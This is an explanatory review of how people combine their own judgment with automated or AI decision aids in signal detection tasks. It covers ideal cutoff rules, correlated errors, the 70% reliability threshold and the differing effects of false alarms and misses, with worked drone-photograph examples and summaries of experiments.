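Operators do not calculate logarithms while searching photographs, so researchers try to work out what they do instead by comparing their performance with the results that various strategies would produce. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) uses seven such strategies, including the ideal version of the shifting cutoff.

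Two of the strategies require an aid that shows how strong its evidence is, instead of only "target" or "no target". In optimal weighting, the operator takes an average of the aid's evidence and their own, weighted in proportion to sensitivity. The combined sensitivity is √(*d′*₁² + *d′*₂²), where *d′*₁ and *d′*₂ are the sensitivities of the operator and the aid. In uniform weighting, the operator weights both equally, and the combined sensitivity is (*d′*₁ + *d′*₂)/√2. Uniform weighting is nearly as good as optimal weighting when the two sensitivities are similar, but if one is less than about 0.41 times the other, it is worse than ignoring the less sensitive source.

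The other three strategies in the table need only a yes-or-no message. In "best decides", the operator or the cue, whichever is more accurate, decides every case. In "probability matching", an operator who disagrees with the cue follows it with a probability equal to its reliability, here 90%. In "coin flip", the operator follows the cue in a random half of the disagreements.

| Strategy | Accuracy in the example |
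|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 93.1% |
| Uniform weighting | 92.5% |
| Shifting cutoff | 91.2% |
| Best decides | 90.0% |
| Probability matching | 88.7% |
| Coin flip | 83.7% |
| Operator alone | 77.3% |

Optimal weighting performs better than the shifting cutoff because reducing the software's evidence to a yes or no discards information about its strength. A message based on overwhelming evidence looks the same as one based on evidence that only slightly favors one answer, so the operator cannot tell which messages to doubt.

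Probability matching wastes information. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a person predicting which of two lights will come on, where the green one comes on 70% of the time. Predicting green on 70% of trials is right 58% of the time, while always predicting green is right 70% of the time. An operator who overrules a good cue at random in one disagreement out of ten makes the same mistake. The ideal operator overrules it slightly more often, in about one disagreement out of eight, but chooses the cases where the photograph gives the strongest evidence against the cue. The students in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, who worked with a 93% reliable aid, came closest to the sensitivity that probability matching predicts.

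Another option, analysed in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), is for one person and an AI to answer separately and for a second person to decide when they differ. With two operators like the one in the example, this would score 91.4%, slightly better than one ideal operator, and neither would need to calculate anything. The second operator would have to look at 28% of the photographs. With a cue that is right 95% of the time, however, the procedure would score only 93%, so following the cue would be better. *Beyond AI advice* similarly finds that people who are poor at telling good advice from bad can still do better by accepting most of the advice of a more accurate AI.

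### When one error is worse than the other

So far, a missed truck and a false report have counted equally. Maniscalco and colleagues handle unequal stakes by multiplying β by a ratio, *Q*. The numerator is how much better a correct answer is than a wrong one when there is no target, and the denominator is the same difference when there is a target. If correct answers have no cost or benefit of their own, *Q* is the cost of a false report divided by the cost of a miss. The rule becomes

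*c* = (ln β + ln *Q*)/*d′*.

Suppose a missed truck is nine times as bad as a false report, because the unit only sends a second drone to look at each reported truck. *Q* is then 1/9. After a "no target" message, this lowers β from 9 to 1 and returns the cutoff to 0, so the operator should ignore the message and report whatever the photograph suggests. After a "target" message, the cutoff drops to −2.93, and the operator should report a truck almost every time.

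This policy misses 11 of the 500 trucks in 1,000 photographs, compared with 44 under the equal-cost cutoffs, but it produces 151 false reports instead of 44. Accuracy falls to 84%, but if each miss counts as nine false reports, total harm falls from 442 to 254. Reporting a truck whenever either the cue or the operator's unaided judgment indicates one gives almost the same result, so this crude policy is close to ideal for this unit even though it is no more accurate than a coin flip.

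For a unit that fires on each report, a false report may be worse than a miss. If it is nine times as bad, a "target" message only brings the cutoff back to 0. The operator should then report a truck only if the photograph itself favours one, even though the message is correct 90% of the time. After a "no target" message, the photograph would have to favour a truck by 81 to 1.

A change in the prevalence or the stakes multiplies both values of β by the same factor, so the ratio between them depends only on the cue. For this cue, the ratio is 81. An operator can therefore learn once how much the cue's message should change the cutoff, and then adjust both cutoffs together when the mission changes.

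### When targets are rare

Operators have much less reason to defer to a 90% accurate cue when targets are rare. Its "target" messages were right 15.5% of the time at a prevalence of 2%. At 1%, the same formula gives 8.3%. Photographs without a truck then outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so a "target" message would be right more often than wrong only if the cue's hit rate were more than 99 times its false-alarm rate. A cue that finds 90% of the trucks would therefore have to mark no more than about 0.9% of the photographs without one.

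If a miss and a false report are equally bad, β after a "target" message is now 11 instead of 0.11, and the cutoff moves from −1.46 to +1.60. The operator should therefore reject a "target" message unless the photograph itself gives strong evidence of a target. In 10,000 photographs with 100 trucks, an operator using this cutoff would find 18 trucks and make about 9 false reports. An ideal operator without the cue would find only about 1 truck. Following every message would find 90 trucks but produce 990 false reports.

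The highest accuracy possible in this case is 99.1%, but the operator reaches it by finding only 18 of the 100 trucks, which is probably too few for any search. Reporting "no truck" every time would score 99.0%. When targets are rare, the calculation has to include how bad a miss is, or the best policy will be to report almost nothing. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false report, that offsets the rarity of trucks, and the cutoffs return to −1.46 and +1.46. The operator then finds 91 of the 100 trucks and makes about 870 false reports.

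### When the operator and the cue make the same mistakes

These combined scores all assume that the operator and the cue err independently. Under this assumption, when a photograph contains a truck, the operator is equally likely to miss it whether or not the cue does, and the same holds for false alarms when there is no truck. Their answers will still often agree, because both are usually right. The operator in the example is wrong on 22.7% of photographs and the cue on 10%, so both should be wrong on 2.3%.

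The cue and the operator probably share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, because both judge the same photograph. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs are hazy. The cue is right on 60% of the hazy ones and 97.5% of the clear ones, so it is still right on 90% overall. The operator's *d′* is 0.3 on the hazy photographs and 1.88 on the clear ones, so the operator is still right on 77.3% overall. Both are now wrong on 39 photographs in 1,000, compared with 23 if their errors were independent.

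| Per 1,000 photographs | Independent errors | Shared haze |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages corrected | 24 | 14 |
| Right messages spoiled | 12 | 13 |
| Gain over following the cue | 12 | 1 |

The haze removes nearly all of the benefit, although neither the operator nor the cue has become less accurate overall. Eighty of the cue's 100 errors are on hazy photographs, where the operator can hardly see anything either. An operator who recognised the haze and chose separate cutoffs for hazy and clear photographs would classify only about 3 more photographs correctly than the cue. Most of the missing information is not in the photographs, so looking at them again would not supply it, though infrared images of the 200 hazy scenes might.

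Correlated errors also limit how much graded evidence can add. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) gives a formula for the sensitivity of an ideal team whose members share some of their noise. For the operator and cue in the example, a correlation of 0.3 between their evidence lowers the accuracy of optimal weighting from 93.1% to about 91%. At a correlation of 0.59, the operator's evidence adds nothing to the software's.

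Measured errors are often far from independent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models detected synthetic legal evidence across 999 images. People's correctness on an image correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, whereas the haze in the example produces a correlation of only 0.13 between the operator's correctness and the cue's. The models' correctness correlated with one another's at 0.66 to 0.84, so a reasonably skilled person would probably be a better check on a program than a second program would.

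A second person is not an independent check on the first either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 10,000 images that 2,571 people had labelled. Three people were all wrong about the same image 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio was only 2.7 for judging emotions in video clips. The image ratio is probably so high partly because three independent errors on easy images would almost never coincide. Still, the 91.4% figure for a second operator who breaks ties is too high if both operators find the same photographs difficult.

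*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) acknowledges that models of people working with AI commonly assume human and AI errors are independent. It defends this assumption for easy cases, where people make few mistakes and those mistakes resemble random slips, but notes that it can fail when visual artefacts mislead both the person and the AI.

Operators may put too much faith in a cue that agrees with them if they treat it as independent evidence when it relies on the same evidence they do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. For example, if the operator and the software both mistake the same shadow for a truck, the software's agreement adds no new evidence, but the operator may feel much more certain.

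Operators who add a cue's evidence to their own can become less accurate than they would be alone. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled a person who combines evidence with an AI in this way and counts the shared part twice. Suppose the person is 77% accurate alone, gives the AI's evidence full weight and already has 90% of that evidence. By their formulas, an AI that is less than about 75% accurate makes the person less accurate, and one that is more than about 78% accurate does better by itself than the two combined. The combination is best only between those figures. If the person already has half of the AI's evidence, the AI never makes the person less accurate, and it does better by itself above about 83%.

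Some disuse of a weak and redundant AI can therefore help, because it also reduces the damage from counting shared evidence twice. In this model, a person who knows how much evidence they share with the AI, and weights it correctly, never does worse than the better of the two alone.

Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap from an experiment in which people answered written multiple-choice questions with the help of an AI. People already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of the evidence of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. An operator and a program working from the same photograph probably share much more evidence, unless the program has something the operator lacks, such as an infrared channel or yesterday's picture of the same barn.

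## How well people use cues of different accuracy

People who work with an accurate yes-or-no cue usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than if they always followed it. The gap between their scores and the best possible scores grows as the cue becomes more accurate.

### Sorting dots with a 93% reliable aid

In 2017 Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 adults recruited at Flinders University in Australia. Participants viewed square images of random blue and orange dots, about 52% of one colour and 48% of the other, and said which colour was more common. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, whose answer appeared for a second before the image. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. After every image they learned whether their answer was correct.

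The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. They would have scored 93% by always copying the aid, and about 95% by using the ideal shifting cutoff at their level of skill. Siding with the aid in a random two-thirds of disagreements would have given them the same 90%.

The software generated the aid's errors at random, so the aid was no more likely to fail on images that people found difficult. The shortfall therefore can't be due to people and the aid tending to err on the same images.

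Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction after each message, but only about half as far as the ideal rule requires. With that mistake alone, a person of their skill would have scored about 93%, so they probably lost accuracy in some other way too. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) suggest one in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, people used numerical readings and an aid's advice to decide whether a signal was present. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people move the cutoff too little on some trials, and on others defer to the aid and ignore their own evidence.

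People did not use the aid better when it gave them more information. In the first and third dot experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". The aid raised sensitivity by 0.48 in the first experiment and by 0.55 in the second, which left the number out. The third experiment also awarded five points for each correct answer and deducted five for each error, but this made little difference. In her thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) also tried confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used all of them inefficiently.

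People seem to combine their judgment better with another person's than with an automated aid's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people came substantially closer to their best possible performance than people paired with an aid did.

### Knives and faces

People judging the colour of a square of dots can see all the evidence at once, so they don't need to search. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants had to find a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results were worse than in the dot task and closest to those of a coin-flip strategy, which follows the aid in half of all disagreements. The results were similar across three experiments, which varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain people were of what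 the target looked like, and how common knives were.

An operator who is 77% accurate alone would reach 85% with this aid by using the coin-flip strategy, 8 points below copying the aid. The result may be weaker because a person who has not found a knife can't easily tell whether there is none or they have not looked in the right place. The experiments do not test that explanation.

People also use automated cues inefficiently when they compare faces. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments that Carragher and Hancock published in 2023. Participants decided whether two images showed the same person, with help from a facial recognition system. They were consistently less accurate than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient strategies. Participants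 could have matched the system's accuracy by always copying its answer, so the comparison with the system alone does not depend on any assumption about shared errors.

### Why better aids leave more accuracy unused

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals. Yet people came close to the best performance possible with their aid only when using the 60% one. This was because the ideal strategy with such a poor aid is to give it very little weight, which is what people tend to do with any aid, and not because they used it more skilfully.

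A fixed habit is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the operator from the drone example, who has a *d′* of 1.5 and is 77.3% accurate alone, moves the cutoff by 0.5 in the direction of every message, however reliable the cue is.

| Cue's reliability | Accuracy with the fixed habit | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| 85% | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| 96% | 88.3% | 96.1% |

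The operator's accuracy improves with the cue, but the loss grows from half a point to almost 8 points.

In *Leaving money on the table*, published online in November 2025, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues tested whether task difficulty has a similar effect, using data collected from 127 people in 2023. Each person did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Aided performance was always below the optimum. It fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which an aid can help most.

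The theory predicts this for anyone who adjusts too little. Halving the operator's sensitivity doubles the distance the cutoff should move. With a 90% reliable cue, the operator in the table loses about 5 points by moving the cutoff only 0.5. If haze lowers the operator's *d′* to 0.75 but doesn't affect the cue, the operator loses about 13 points with the same shift. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that one cause of disuse is that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder. Their experiment confirms the 2020 result on reliability and extends it to difficulty, but it doesn't explain why people adjust too little.

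People adjust somewhat to a cue's accuracy. Schuler (2024), in the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found in a meta-analysis that as an aid's messages became more likely to be right, people checked fewer of them and followed more without checking.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied speed as well as accuracy in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. In each of two experiments, 36 students in Taiwan decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than guessing. A different cartoon figure represented each aid.

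When students worked with one aid at a time, the 82% aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only about 1 point over working alone, which could be chance. The 50% aid slowed students down but had no clear effect on accuracy, so they seem to have largely disregarded its advice. When the two aids and unaided trials alternated at random, the 82% aid clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes, but students were slower with either aid than without one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students judged each message on its merits because they had trouble tracking which aid was which.

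Zhang and colleagues compared aided performance with unaided performance, so these results do not measure how far aided performance was from optimal. The results probably also understate automation bias. The first experiment excluded four students who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers concluded that these students were not engaging with the task, but the students may have been following the aid.

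### The 70% threshold

According to a widely cited rule, an aid that is less than about 70% reliable does more harm than good. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who drew 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 20 studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) re-examined the synthesis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* and counted 16 studies, not 20.

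Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons received 2 or −2. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold at about 75%, and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

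This scoring treats small and large improvements alike if both are statistically significant. Rein and colleagues instead measured the size of each effect. They kept nine of the studies, dropped the others mainly because those lacked a suitable unaided comparison, and added three. Their fitted line crossed zero benefit at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

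The evidence for harm is even thinner, because only two of the 12 studies contained any comparison in which people did worse with the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, with the aid supporting a secondary job. Without those two studies, there is no threshold to estimate. In one of the other 10 studies, a 67% reliable aid produced very large improvements in a visual search task. In one of the two that found harm, people flying simulated drones did slightly worse with an 80% reliable aid, although that difference could be due to chance.

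A single threshold is also doubtful on theoretical grounds, because the threshold depends on how the operator uses the cue. An operator who used every cue ideally would ignore useless ones, so would never do worse with a cue. The table gives the reliability below which a cue lowers accuracy for operators of different skill, when half of the images contain a target.

| Operator's accuracy alone | Threshold if the operator copies every message | Threshold if the operator treats every cue as 90% reliable |
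|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 64% |
| 77% | 77% | 72% |
| 89% | 89% | 74% |

An average across studies could easily land near 70% without describing any particular operator.

Rare targets make the threshold even less useful. When only 2% of photographs contain a truck, copying a 90% reliable cue is less accurate than never reporting a truck. But a cue with a low predictive value can still help. In one search experiment that Rein and colleagues included, the aid was 75% reliable and only 23% of its "target" messages were correct, yet people did much better with it than without it.

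The relative harm of misses and false reports also matters. Suppose again that half of the photographs contain a truck, and that a missed truck does nine units of harm and a false report does one. Copying a 90% reliable cue on 1,000 photographs produces 50 misses and 50 false reports, for a total of 500 units. An unaided operator with a *d′* of 1.5 who uses the cutoff that minimizes total harm misses about 7 trucks and makes about 381 false reports, for a total of about 440 units. This operator would therefore do better without the cue than by copying it, even though the cue is far more accurate.

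A system's measured reliability can depend on which cases analysts count. Rein and colleagues wanted a reliability threshold for software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. The software's reliability was well above 65% when they counted all the pairs of aircraft that it had correctly left unmarked. When they left those pairs out, its reliability fell below 39%, the bottom of their confidence interval. In many of those pairs, the aircraft were so far apart that a controller would never have worried about them, so correctly leaving them unmarked is weak evidence that the warnings help.

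### Does the aid advise the operator or trigger the response?

Two operators can follow a cue equally often for different reasons. One may weigh the cue against the image, while the other answers from the cue alone. Researchers have tried to distinguish these strategies with models that predict both what an operator chooses and how long the choice takes.

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) fitted such a model in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Twenty-four people watched pairs of aircraft fly toward an intersection and had eight seconds to decide whether each pair would come too close together. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

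In the model, evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up in separate tallies, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. A "conflict" message from the aid can either speed up the "conflict" tally (excitation) or slow down the "no conflict" tally (inhibition). Excitation might trigger a response before the person has taken in much about the aircraft. Inhibition makes the person less likely to disagree with the aid, but it can't produce an answer by itself, because the "conflict" tally still needs evidence from the display.

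| Aid's message | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Time with aid | Time without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The times are for correct answers, and the unaided figures come from matching pairs of aircraft. Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and people who answered correctly despite wrong advice took almost half a second longer. In the model, most of the aid's influence came from inhibition. Participants used the aid as an adviser, possibly because they were warned in the instructions that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be substantially larger than for rejecting right advice.

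A second experiment suggests that how people use an aid depends on its reliability. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser. With the 95% aid, the message itself added evidence directly toward the recommended answer, so it was more able to trigger that response. This effect was stronger in people who trusted the aid more, but in the 2021 experiment trust was not significantly related to how much the aid helped or harmed accuracy.

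People can let a very reliable aid trigger their responses and still give it too little weight, because the aid's direct influence can grow with reliability yet remain smaller than 95% reliability would justify. The model's estimates of excitation and inhibition come from choices and response times, and a different model might divide the aid's influence differently.

### How people can reject good advice and still accept wrong cues

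Suppose the operator in the drone example follows a 90% reliable cue in a random two-thirds of the cases where they disagree with it, roughly as the participants in the dot task appeared to do. The table compares this operator with others who have the same eyesight but use the cue differently. It covers 1,000 photographs, and the cue is right on 900 of them.

| How the operator uses the cue | Right messages rejected | Wrong messages accepted | Accuracy |
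|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal cutoffs | 12 | 76 | 91.2% |
| Sides with the cue in two-thirds of disagreements | 68 | 74 | 85.8% |
| Ignores the cue | 204 | 23 | 77.3% |
| Copies the cue | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |

The operator who sides with the cue at random accepts 74 of its 100 errors, and the ideal operator accepts even more. But the random operator rejects correct messages more than five times as often as the ideal operator does. A high rate of accepting wrong cues can therefore look like serious automation bias even when the operator is showing disuse or making the best possible use of the cue.

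Common definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance obscure this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure dependence on AI, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By those definitions, every operator in the table who looks at the photographs shows both. But the cue doesn't cause all of the accepted errors. The operator who ignores it still agrees with 23 of its wrong messages, because that operator independently makes the same mistakes.

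Whether people rely on an aid too much also depends on the stakes, as the 2021 air traffic experiment shows. Participants averaged about 92% accuracy with the aid, compared with 89% on their own and 90% for the aid alone. They could have reached about 95% with ideal use, so in terms of accuracy they gave the aid too little weight.

But participants' rewards depended on more than accuracy. In the aided blocks, they earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for wrongly rejecting the aid's advice and lost nine for wrongly accepting it. At their average accuracies, they would have earned about 373 points per block of 600 decisions. They would have earned about 415 if they had ignored the aid and stayed at 89% accuracy, and none if they had copied it every time. By this measure, they gave the aid too much weight. They did not know the exact penalties, so this was not necessarily a failure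 of reasoning.

In other cases people reject good advice and accept bad advice because they can't tell the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the simplest display, participants followed 67.8% of its correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice, for an overall score of 61.8%. They would have scored 75% by always following the AI. The richest display, which added explanations and separate advice for each type of input, raised the score to 66.9%. Participants then followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

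An average can also combine people with opposite faults. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI. Some strong teams rejected too much of its correct advice, while some weak teams gave up their own correct answers. If both groups relied more on the AI, the strong teams would do better and the weak teams would do worse.

### Possible reasons

The experiments establish the shortfall much more firmly than its causes. One proposed cause is that people underestimate aids. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which people expected automation to be perfect, so each error lowered their opinion of it too far. In one simulated warehouse task, the aid was 75% reliable for everyone, but people told it was 60% or 75% reliable underestimated its reliability. Underestimation can't fully explain the results of the dot experiments unless participants disbelieved the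 93% figure, which 100 or more rounds of feedback should have helped to confirm.

Overconfidence may also lead people to underuse reliable aids. Someone who believes they are 95% accurate has good reason to overrule a 93% reliable aid. Zhang and colleagues cite a visual search study in which people used an aid more when the task was labeled "difficult", whatever its actual difficulty. When a task labeled difficult also offered a higher reward, they relied more on themselves. If operators behave the same way, they may ignore a good cue when the stakes are highest.

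The effort of checking a cue explains some results better than others. Operators who are busy with a second task have a reason to accept a cue without checking it, and in Schuler's experiments people gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to give more attention to a tracking task. This may be why the clearest harm in the studies behind the 70% threshold came from flight simulations with several tasks. In the dot task, however, avoiding effort would have led participants to accept the aid's answer too often, because it appeared first and copying it was easiest. Instead, they overruled it too often.

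When people accept advice by default, incentives may change how they use it. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to an AI almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgment, even though its advice was usually wrong. When people were rewarded for accuracy, they asked for advice less and overrode it more. The tasks were not visual, and the result is an exception to the usual finding that people move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice.

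People are probably also more likely to follow a wrong cue when it marks an object that resembles the target. In the air traffic task, the aid failed on randomly chosen trials, so the evidence on the display was as clear as usual, and people still reached the right answer 73% of the time. When Warden and colleagues' arrow pointed at an object designed to look like the target, people were right only 13% of the time. Even an operator who checks a lookalike carefully may mistake it for the target and agree with the cue. The two experiments also differed in their displays, tasks and reliance on memory, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap the lookalike caused.

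## How false alarms and missed targets affect operators differently

False alarms tend to make operators slower to act when a cue signals a target. Misses tend to make them keep watching for targets when no cue appears, which takes time from their other work. A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so it matters which does more harm, but experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

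### The alert threshold

The alert threshold is the strength of evidence the software requires before it signals a target. Moving this threshold, like moving the operator's cutoff, only trades false alarms against missed targets.

The drone unit's cue, which marks 90% of the photographs that contain a truck and 10% of those that don't, has a *d′* of about 2.56. The table shows how the same software would perform at two other thresholds, again with 20 trucks in 1,000 photographs.

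| Alert threshold | Trucks marked | Trucks missed | False alarms | "Target" messages that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 176 | 9.7% |
| Medium (as before) | 18 | 2 | 98 | 15.5% |
| High | 14 | 6 | 20 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds four more trucks and adds 78 false alarms. Lowering it again adds another 78 false alarms but finds only one more truck.

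According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), designers typically choose a low alert threshold because they assume that misses are more harmful than false alarms.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance. A well-informed operator's compliance should depend only on how often "target" messages are right, and their reliance only on how often "no target" messages are right. The shifting-cutoff rule implies the same. If a cue never misses a target, operators should rely on it completely when it reports no target, even if most of its alerts are false.

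This leads to different predictions for the two kinds of error when the operator also has another task. If false alarms are common, the operator is expected to be slow to leave the other task when an alert sounds, and may ignore some alerts. The other task is not expected to suffer while the cue is silent. If misses are common, the operator is expected to respond to alerts at once, but to keep checking the raw data (the image or gauges that the software is monitoring) while the cue is silent, so the other task is expected to suffer then.

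### Simulated drone flights

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems for failures. When the automated aid was unreliable, its false alarms were generally associated with poorer detection of failures, and its misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

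A similar experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also tracked where people looked. The main job of the 39 student pilots was to fly to assigned targets and report on them. They also searched the camera view for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures, of which there were 10. The aid sounded an alert for failures, so target search was one of the tasks competing with gauge monitoring.

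One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two had aids that Wickens and colleagues describe as 60% reliable. One aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would occur. In the table, "busy" means that the pilot was inspecting a target when the failure or alert occurred.

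| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of looking time on the camera view when not busy | 50% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
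| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The delays before pilots looked at the gauges fit Meyer's predictions. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked about 4 seconds after an alert, as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, hardly faster than pilots who had no alert at all. The false-alarm group also seems to have spent about 7 seconds studying the gauges before responding. Without an aid, the average first look came after the average response, so the two averages apparently cover different events and the 7-second figure is rough.

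As predicted, pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid did, but they detected fewer failures when busy. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets, although the differences between groups on that task could be due to chance.

False alarms also had an effect that Meyer's distinction does not predict. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid could have largely ignored the gauges while it was silent, because it missed only one failure, but they looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid did. The false alarms seem to have made them trust the aid less both when it was silent and when it gave an alert.

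When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and all three aids shortened response times. The imperfect aids harmed performance mostly when pilots were busy. The evidence is limited because the statistical tests cover only about 30 pilots and each imperfect aid made only four errors.

In a later drone simulation, operators and an automated aid both searched for military targets. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found that even a 60% reliable aid helped with this difficult search. But performance got worse when the researchers directed operators' attention to an aid prone to false alarms.

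### Do false alarms do more harm?

The main evidence that false alarms and missed targets affect operators differently comes from Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which the students had to monitor for values outside a safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half the trials contained a failure.

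The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. The miss-prone aid sounded in 8 of the 40 trials with a failure and never gave a false alarm. Each aid was therefore right on 48 of the 80 trials.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse on the gauge task. Their *d′* was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone aid and 3.03 without an aid. They took 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 and 0.82 seconds. Their tracking error before an alert or failure was also higher than with the miss-prone aid (243 compared with 182), but the difference could be due to chance. Students with either imperfect aid tracked much less accurately than those with a perfect aid.

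Misses did not appear to reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, so Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms were more harmful overall than misses.

However, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 trials and the miss-prone aid on 8, so students with the false-alarm-prone aid were interrupted nine times as often. Alerts were also so likely that these students had reason to read the difficult gauge in advance, which would have hurt their tracking even if they trusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues consider both explanations but doubt that reading ahead accounts for the result, because the students with the false-alarm-prone aid also took longer to decide.

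Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite effect when they lowered an alert threshold. Two groups of 12 student pilots did a tracking task while an aid warned of aircraft on a collision course. The simple on-off version of the aid was 75% reliable for both groups. In 80 cases, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms for one group, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms for the group with the lower threshold. Pilots with more false alarms had higher sensitivity (a *d′* of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and about 11% less tracking error. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in sensitivity. The experiment compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a balanced one, so it does not show how a miss-prone aid would have performed.

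Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to reproduce the greater harm from false alarms in a baggage-screening experiment from Flinders University. McCarley had also worked on the gauge experiment. Participants used an aid prone to either false alarms or misses, which was 95% reliable according to Bartlett's thesis. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets readily, some to be cautious and some to be neutral.

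The experiment found no evidence in accuracy or response times that false alarms did more harm than misses overall, which casts doubt on the claim that they do. People did report targets faster with the miss-prone aid. This fits Meyer's prediction about compliance and is consistent with the claim that false alarms slow responses to alerts.

### Why the experiments disagree

The aids differed greatly in how often their alerts were correct. If half of 100 bags contain a target, a 95% reliable aid that makes only false alarms is correct in 50 of its 55 "target" messages, or 91%. The false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment was correct in 40 of 72, or 56%. Five false alarms in 100 bags may be too few to affect operators much.

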